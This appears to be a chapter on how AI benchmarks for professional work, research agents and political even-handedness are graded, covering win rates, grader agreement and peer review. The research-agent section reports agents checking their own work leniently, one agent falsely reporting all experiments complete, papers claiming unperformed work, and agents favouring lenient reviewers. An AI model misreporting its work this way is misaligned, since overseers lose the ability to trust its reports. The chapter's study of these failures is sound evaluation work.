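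The most common reason graders gave for Claude, Gemini and Grok losing in 2025 was that they had not followed the request. Gemini and Grok often announced a file but didn't deliver it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions best and was strong on accuracy; when it lost, the main reason was formatting. Claude's documents and slides looked better than GPT-5's. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and GPT-5 led on plain text, so a test with more plain-text tasks might have narrowed or reversed Claude's lead.

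OpenAI also tried to improve GPT-5's presentation with a longer prompt. More than half of the model's PDFs had contained stray black squares. In the new prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to turn every page into an image, inspect it and correct any faults. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because OpenAI also instructed the model to check its work for mistakes.

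Graders were right to penalise a slide whose text runs off the edge, since nobody can read the missing text. It's less clear how they treated work that looked good but was slightly wrong. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, object that outsiders don't know what OpenAI did to make graders think like paying customers and look past superficial features.

### What to do with a tie

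Suppose a model wins 38% of its comparisons, ties 10% and loses 52%. Its score is 38% if only wins count, 43% if a tie counts as half a win, and 48% if a tie counts as a full win.

OpenAI's headline figures count ties as successes, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, shows wins alone by default. The difference is easy to miss. TechRadar described Claude's 47.6% as the share of cases in which the AI did better than the expert, although it includes ties. Brand and Burnham give the full split for two later models, and the counting rule changes the gap between them a good deal:

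| | Wins only | Tie = half a win | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 60.5% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points in the first column and by three in the last. A customer could reasonably decide to pay extra for it based on the first column but not based on the last.

Counting ties as successes also means that a model equal to the experts would score above 50%. Two equally good experts who tied 10% of the time would each win 45% of their comparisons, so both would score 55%. They would each score 50% if a tie counted as half a win. Claude's 47.6% under OpenAI's rule was therefore further from equality than it appeared.

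### How often professionals agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score a grader's verdict as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the expert's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between two professionals averaged 71%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5, and its agreement with professionals averaged 66%.

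Chance accounts for much of both figures. If two graders ignored the work and gave random verdicts in the proportions of the earlier example (38% wins, 10% ties and 52% losses), their average agreement would be about 51%. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives roughly 0.4 for two professionals and 0.3 for a professional and the automated grader. These estimates are rough because the real proportions differed from model to model. By this measure, the automated grader's agreement with professionals beyond chance is about a quarter lower than their agreement with each other, a larger shortfall than the five-point gap suggests.

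One professional's verdict on one stage plot is therefore weak evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons removes most of the random disagreement, but not the effect of preferences that most graders share. The automated grader agreed with professionals least on the work of capable OpenAI models, as one would expect if it were biased towards models from its own family. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for instance when a task required internet access or hearing sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

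### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with model judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, and most published comparisons now come from GDPval-AA, a version without it. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks, with the same requests and reference files. Every model works in the company's own software, which provides a command line and a web browser. Model judges compare pairs of deliverables without knowing which model made them, and the company turns their verdicts into ratings on a scale like Arena's.

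According to Brand and Burnham, Gemini 3 Pro judged the first version of GDPval-AA by comparing models only with one another, so the ratings did not measure how any model compared with a person. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2, which set human performance at 1,000 points and used a rotating panel of judges. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GDPval-AA among its results for professional work and gave no human-graded score.

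The two versions rank models similarly but not identically. In April 2026 both ranked GPT-5.5 first. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 in the professionals' verdicts, by 83.0% to 80.3%, but Opus is ahead in an archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. The models worked in different software in the two versions, so the difference in ranking may not be due to the judges.

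The model judges and the professionals differ more on the distances between models than on their order. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 has 1,494 points on version 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 962. Under the rating formula, GPT-5.5 would win about 94% of comparisons against a human rated 1,000, and Gemini would win about 45%. The professionals' figures, with ties counted as successes, were 84.9% and 67.3%. Taken literally, these figures mean the model judges rated GPT-5.5 higher than the professionals did, and Gemini much lower.

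By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had set its scale by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points, so a rating no longer shows directly whether a model's work beats a professional's. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error were about 26 points, too large to settle the order of these three. No OpenAI model was among the top fifteen entries.

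### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

A buyer with no expert's version to fall back on may care more about whether the agent's work is good enough than about whether it beats an expert's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked graders whether the agent's work was good enough. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built the index from 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. One project asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another for a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". On average, the freelancers spent 29 hours on a project and charged $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less.

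The agent receives the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and each judges it unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as true to the brief as the freelancer's, or acceptable and better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority chooses one of the last two verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

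At launch the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Almost half of the deliverables were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

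The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts at launch, compared with 71% in GDPval. We can't conclude from this that they recognise the same successes, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. When the evaluators compared two agents' work instead, with three possible verdicts, they agreed 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents improve.

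The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The center adjusted the judge until it accepted older models' work at the same rate as humans did, then tested it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rates, but it ranked the models almost correctly.

One project shows what such a judge can miss. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge would need to be able to operate 3D software to discover this.

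### Preferred or accepted

The same models look very different on the two benchmarks:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 38.8% | 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index, accepted | 1.7% | 6.3% |

Acceptance can be a higher or lower standard than winning the comparison. Suppose the expert's stage plot is superb and the model's is plain but complete. The model loses, although the band could send the model's plot to every venue. If both plots leave out the accordion's DI box and the model's is easier to read, the model wins, although neither plot is acceptable.

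OpenAI's data suggest that the models' losing work was often acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts judged the model's work better after all, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar". On these ratings, about 71% of the losing work was usable. If all the winning and tied work was usable too, about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable (39% + 0.71 × 61%).

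So asking whether the work was acceptable would probably have doubled GPT-5's score on GDPval's tasks. Its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index must have other causes, most likely the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research, writing and office documents, while the index is mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Length seems to matter less, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The first agents may also have done badly because, as Brand and Burnham point out, they had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. But the 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts, and GPT-5.5 still failed on more than nine projects in ten.

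Neither percentage represents professional work in general. GDPval is more informative for an employer who wants a first draft of a report, and the index is more informative for one who wants a finished animation.

### One delivery, no questions

In both benchmarks the agent gets one request and delivers once, whereas people at work ask what the client meant. The stage plot request puts the drum kit "center down stage", which in theatre means at the front, although drummers usually sit at the back. A technician would probably call the band to check, but the agent has to guess.

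Patwardhan and colleagues accept this criticism and tested part of it. They cut the requests to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The agent still couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured only how well it guesses. They plan more interactive tasks for later versions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and concede that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at such work.

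Brand and Burnham add that the tasks lack the irrelevant files and unwritten policies of an office. They think even near-perfect scores would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that agents replace whole jobs. That seems fair, since in GDPval someone has already done the delegating by writing a precise request.

A grader who picks the wrong deliverable loses nothing, but a professional who uses it is responsible for it and has to check it first. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what that costs. If the professional tries the model once and redoes the job when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

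*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the chance that the work is good enough and *H* the time to do the job by hand. For GPT-5 the averages are roughly 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, against 404 without the model. GPT-5 produces its work 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which wins less often, the expert would be slower than without any help.

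This estimate leaves out the cost of rare catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. The experts who rated GPT-5's losing deliverables were to call one catastrophic if using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. They rated about 3% of these deliverables catastrophic, which is about one in 55 of everything GPT-5 produced. By the paper's figures, GPT-5 saves around $55 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophe in ten, one would get through every 550 tasks, and it would wipe out the savings from those tasks if it cost more than about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost that much and a bad stage plot rarely would, but a win rate counts each as one loss.

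The estimate leaves out experts' own serious mistakes and the time someone would spend reviewing their work, which makes the model look worse than it should. But the severity ratings covered only GPT-5's losing work, so they don't show whether experts cause disasters more or less often than one time in 55.

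## Open-ended research: the original authors grade the agent

In GDPval, an expert decided what the stage plot should contain before any model drew one, but researchers have to decide for themselves what their work should contain. They start with an unanswered question, choose the evidence that would settle it, and sometimes discover halfway through that they chose badly. To test whether agents can work this way, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions of two papers that were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

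If a paper is unpublished, an agent cannot have memorised its findings and cannot look them up online. Its authors have also spent months on the question, so they know from experience which approaches fail, whereas an ordinary reviewer with a few hours usually doesn't.

### Two questions and six days

Both teams had submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute supplied a question about the personalities of language models. Training can make a model more formal or more cheerful by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They asked whether such changes form a structured space in which researchers can measure, control and combine traits.

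Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied a question about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

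Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each agent had $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit, a Linux machine and web access. The authors helped set these budgets and gave no hints about promising approaches. The deadline was five days, but the team extended it by one because the drafts were still weak. The team also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable.

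Africa and Nguyen rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

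The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulties. The agent working on tabular data considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after small tests on mostly artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals it had tried don't work, so the experiments had probably given the right answers. But Nguyen called the step from a few failures to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The paper also proposed a simpler alarm, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and only 0.60 on real data.

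The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results. It studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed.

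Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon dead ends, a weak sense of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers were ten pages long, one over the NeurIPS limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The study's design may have contributed to the failures, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed.

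To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding and using a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place. But it made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went to trying one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and the paper again made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues assessed this run themselves and published no review of it by an original author, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of the grade an author would give.

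### The agents' own reviewers

Before the authors saw its work, each agent could send its draft to a second AI agent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made. It called the five traits hand-picked and noted that negative results for six home-made statistics do not rule out all the others.

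The agents responded to the AI reviewer mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This may be because the reviewer listed serious faults among many small ones, so the agents treated them as equally important. If an original author says that the choice of data invalidates the main claim, the researcher knows to start again, but the same remark in a list of twenty looks like something to mention under limitations. In the terms used for the merger briefing, the reviewer used most of the right criteria but weighted them wrongly. It was also too mild, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the original authors rejected outright.

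The agents could also consult several outside AI reviewing tools, which disagreed. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between two models that reviewed the same five AI-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. For one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions, and Muse recommended major revisions or rejection. An agent that can choose its reviewer can therefore get a better grade by choosing a lenient one, much as a company could choose its best variant on Arena.

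Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that AI reviewers can recognise bad research and that developers could train agents on their verdicts, but point out that both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Im's strictest judge of customer-service agents, for example, also failed most of the good work. Researchers would have to test AI reviewers on good papers before trusting the rejections.

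### Authors as graders

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have lowered the scores. Researchers tend to think highly of their own work, so they may well undervalue a different approach. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors at NeurIPS 2021 typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the conference accepted about 26%.

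Africa's review shows a trace of this. In a side comment that Africa would have left out of a real review, Africa says the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was to create a space that developers could use when they train future personalities. Nobody had told the agent about that aim. In the formal part of the review, Africa also asks for a practical use, which is fair to ask of any paper but close to the same complaint.

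Most of the other objections don't depend on whose approach is better. The AI reviewers raised several of them without knowing what the authors had done, and anyone can count the pages or see that most of the data are artificial. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the lack of blinding is not ideal, but they argue that the papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge for themselves. For now, outsiders can do this only for the paper on personality traits. The original paper on tabular data was still unpublished when the evaluation appeared, so the team withheld the agent's version and the detailed logs.

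Africa, Voudouris and Nguyen also co-wrote the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, one of its five core members, co-wrote the original paper on tabular data. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a view these results support. They disclose this and recruited collaborators with other opinions, some of whom blame the agents' failures on faulty logic or stubbornness instead of a lack of creativity. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. That would help more than disclosure, because an opponent could object to the choice of questions before the agents start.

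Two papers are also a very small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of an agent's chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. If that was right, two agents would both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so two rejections are only weak evidence against the estimate. The very low scores and the similar mistakes across runs are more informative than the number of rejections. Each paper also had only one review, and even co-authors can disagree about quality. In the NeurIPS 2021 survey, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

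### Blind peer review

A developer who wants graders with no stake in the question can send an agent's paper to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote it. To measure how reliable such reviews are, the chairs of NeurIPS gave about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%).

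At the 2021 acceptance rate, two committees that accepted papers at random would disagree on 35% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35, close to the estimates for the physicians in HealthBench and the professionals in GDPval. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees from the review scores of ICLR, another machine learning conference, and reproduced the 2021 result, so the problem is probably not limited to NeurIPS.

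The disagreement is worse among accepted papers. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Accepting fewer papers would not help, since in 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the cause in the scores from 2014, when they had chaired the conference. They treated each score as a sum:

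score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general strictness + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence don't want to eliminate these differences, because varied opinions can keep committees from all rejecting the same unusual kind of work.

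Because of this randomness, an agent can get a paper accepted by luck. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. Another developer, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, though.

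We know that Sakana submitted three papers, which makes its result easier to interpret. Without that number, an acceptance would be weak evidence of how often a system produces good research. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If a developer submitted ten such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 80% (1 − 0.851¹⁰), and with three papers it would be 38%. Very bad papers would have a lower chance, but a developer can easily have an agent write more papers and doesn't have to disclose the rejections. The workshop had a different acceptance threshold, so these figures are only a rough guide to AI Scientist-v2's chances.

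If developers had to list every paper in a public register before review, readers could calculate the acceptance rate themselves. They still would not know whether an accepted finding was correct, because NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

### Fixing the standard in advance

In the shadow evaluation, authors gave an overall verdict after reading the agent's paper. Authors can also decide what a good result must contain before any agent starts. In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark by Starace and colleagues, the agent has to reproduce an already published machine learning paper from scratch, and the paper's authors help write the rubric.

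The rubric is a tree whose root is the whole reproduction. The root branches into the paper's main results, and each result branches into the code, experiments and measurements it needs. The leaves are requirements narrow enough for a judge to check, such as training the model on the right dataset. Each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores beneath it, so an agent that builds the method correctly but never finishes the last experiment gets partial credit.

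Reproduction is much easier to grade because the original authors have already chosen the question, method, data and comparisons. The agents in the shadow evaluation made those choices badly. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have become far better at reproducing published research over the past two years, so agents can score well on reproduction and still have two papers rejected.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used rubrics in *Into the Unknown* to grade research that nobody had done yet. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each scientist listed the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The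 agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, so they knew what the judge would look for.

Nine agents, some using newer models than those Kirgis and colleagues had tested, wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying 84% of the requirements specific to the research direction, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 80%. Lee and colleagues read a sample of 64 logs and found habits that had also appeared in the shadow evaluation. In 34 cases the agent noticed it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 58 it checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that compared the results with the same incomplete schedule and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

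The result of zero out of 135 depends partly on the scoring rule, which fails a paper for missing a single requirement. If a rubric had 30 requirements and the judge wrongly failed a flawless paper on each one 2% of the time, that paper would pass only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). If meeting 90% of the scientist's success conditions were enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers would meet that part of the standard. Many failures also concerned records rather than science. The judge found that 128 papers had missing or inadequate files, while 83 missed scientific targets.

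GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the best contestant graded itself and its competitors. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues showed the original scientists three anonymous papers each, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They then checked whether the rubric had addressed each of the scientists' criticisms and whether the judge had reached the same verdict:

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Judge agreed |
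|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its aim | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics and the judge did very well on the task the scientists had given them. On scientific quality, the rubrics addressed three quarters of the criticisms, but the judge agreed with the scientist on fewer than half. One scientist complained that a paper did not "tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had given that paper full credit for discussing the literature because it included all the comparisons. The test covered only criticisms, so it does not show how often the judge would fail work that a scientist admired. The sample also included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so we cannot tell whether it favoured its own work.

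The two studies also give opposite impressions of the agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to hide or misrepresent results, and praised it for giving up attractive claims that its experiments did not support. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, including all 15 by Claude Opus 4.8. The most common faults were differences between the paper and its code, numbers that contradicted the records, and claims about work the agent had not done.

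Different definitions probably explain much of this. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a conclusion more attractive, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for one untrustworthy statement, whatever its purpose. The agents in the shadow evaluation were also told to check their helpers' work, and they caught five invented or misreported results before the final draft. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is more useful for judging whether the model tries to deceive, and the one by Lee and colleagues for judging whether its numbers are reliable.

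### Before and after the work is done

Grading a research idea takes much less work than grading a finished project. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the two grades agree. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by researchers. For the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and reviewers judged the results. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. In Lee and colleagues' summary, the model's ideas largely lost their apparent novelty.

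An idea can seem original because nobody has tried it, and people may have avoided it for good reason. A proposal also leaves out most of the decisions that determine whether a project works, such as which data to use and what to compare the method with. Reviewers have to guess at these decisions, and they guess charitably, whereas in a finished project they can see what was done. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' research proposals with real papers, therefore has its reviewers rate feasibility and expected success as well as originality, though the feasibility and success ratings are still predictions.

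Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluation would have done quite well if Africa and Nguyen had graded them on their first hypotheses. Six days later, the two rejected the agents' papers. An evaluation that stopped at the proposal would have missed nearly everything that went wrong, because the agents were weakest at deciding what to do after an experiment failed.

Agents have trouble with such predictions too. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. The researchers ran all of them and compared the results with the models' predictions. The models were worse at judging their proposals than at making them, which matters because an agent with a limited budget has to choose which idea to pursue.

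Some judgements may not be possible even when a paper is finished. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a crude measure of influence, but the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognise weak papers and can't tell which good ones will be influential.

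If that also holds for authors reviewing an agent's work, the scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are fairly reliable. A score of 5 would be harder to interpret, because it would show only that the reviewing author could find no fault in the paper. Other researchers might need years to learn whether its findings were useful, and by then the agent would be long out of date.

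## Political even-handedness: developers and governments define neutrality

Researchers disagree about which papers matter, but almost all agree that a paper's numbers should match its experiments. People agree less about how a model should answer when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Some want both positions set out at equal length, some want the model to follow the evidence even if it favours one side, and others trust any answer that most people consider fair. Since 2025, developers, political scientists and the US government have turned ideas like these into tests and rules that sometimes give conflicting results for the same models.

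### Anthropic: equal help for both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps people on opposite sides equally well. A program sends the model two requests on the same topic, for instance one from a Democratic and one from a Republican point of view on healthcare. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories.

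Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the replies. For even-handedness, it checks whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on it, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Ranking the models by how often they acknowledge the other side would have put a different one first. Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%, and Gemini did it less often than any of them. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which put it behind Grok and Llama, and corrected the figure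 eleven days later. A higher rate isn't obviously better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats.

Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions from its own app, which call for balance on political questions, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

The grader was also one of the models being evaluated, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Most pairs pass, so chance inflates both figures. If every grader passed about 90% of pairs, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.56 for the two models and only 0.17 for the people. The models' consistency is useful, but the human figure suggests that people barely share an understanding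 of even-handedness.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how GPT-5 and Claude graded some pairs of replies differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. Claude marked such pairs as failures because one user had received an argument and the other had not. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so its 66% score depends more on the choice of grader than the other scores do.

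### OpenAI: five kinds of bias

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test that uses single questions instead of matched requests. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging in wording from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization". The charged conservative question says the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military.

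GPT-5 thinking grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of an issue when the user didn't ask for that;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI tested only its own models. The older o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while replies to charged questions showed a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. But the five questions on a topic differ in subject as well as slant. On family values, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, and the mildly liberal one is about women's reproductive choices.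 Some of the difference in bias may therefore come from the questions' subjects.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one reply in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones.

### The Model Spec as a standard

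OpenAI took its definition of objectivity from its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company wrote reference replies to illustrate that standard and used them to develop the grader's instructions.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should normally treat a user's instructions as the best sign of what the user values, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped many detailed style rules because it expects more capable models to use judgement where no rule applies.

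Critics can hold a developer to a published standard. If ChatGPT lectures a user about politics, the user can point to the passage the lecture violates. But the five values can conflict on a political request. When someone asks for a one-sided essay, faithfulness is a reason to write it without interruptions, but honesty is a reason to flag a weak claim. The fewer detailed rules the document contains, the more the grader has to decide how to weigh the values, as with a rubric that lists criteria without points.

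### One pair of requests, three definitions

Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that cities should cap rents to keep housing affordable, and another asks for an essay against caps. Most economists think strict caps reduce the supply of rental housing over time, but they also tend to accept that caps help tenants already in capped flats stay there. Whether a city should favour those tenants over people still looking for a home is a question of values, on which economists have no special authority.

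The table lists three invented ways to answer the two users, with the verdict that each definition of neutrality would probably give:

| Replies | Equal treatment | Expert consensus | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally confident essays, but the one for caps denies any effect on supply | Pass | Fail | Probably pass |
| The essay for caps concedes that supply may shrink, and the other concedes nothing | Doubtful | Pass | Supporters of caps may object |
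| A full essay against caps, and a paragraph on how complex the issue is for the other user | Fail with Claude as grader, possibly pass with GPT-5 | Pass | Fail if people see both replies, possibly pass if they see only the second |

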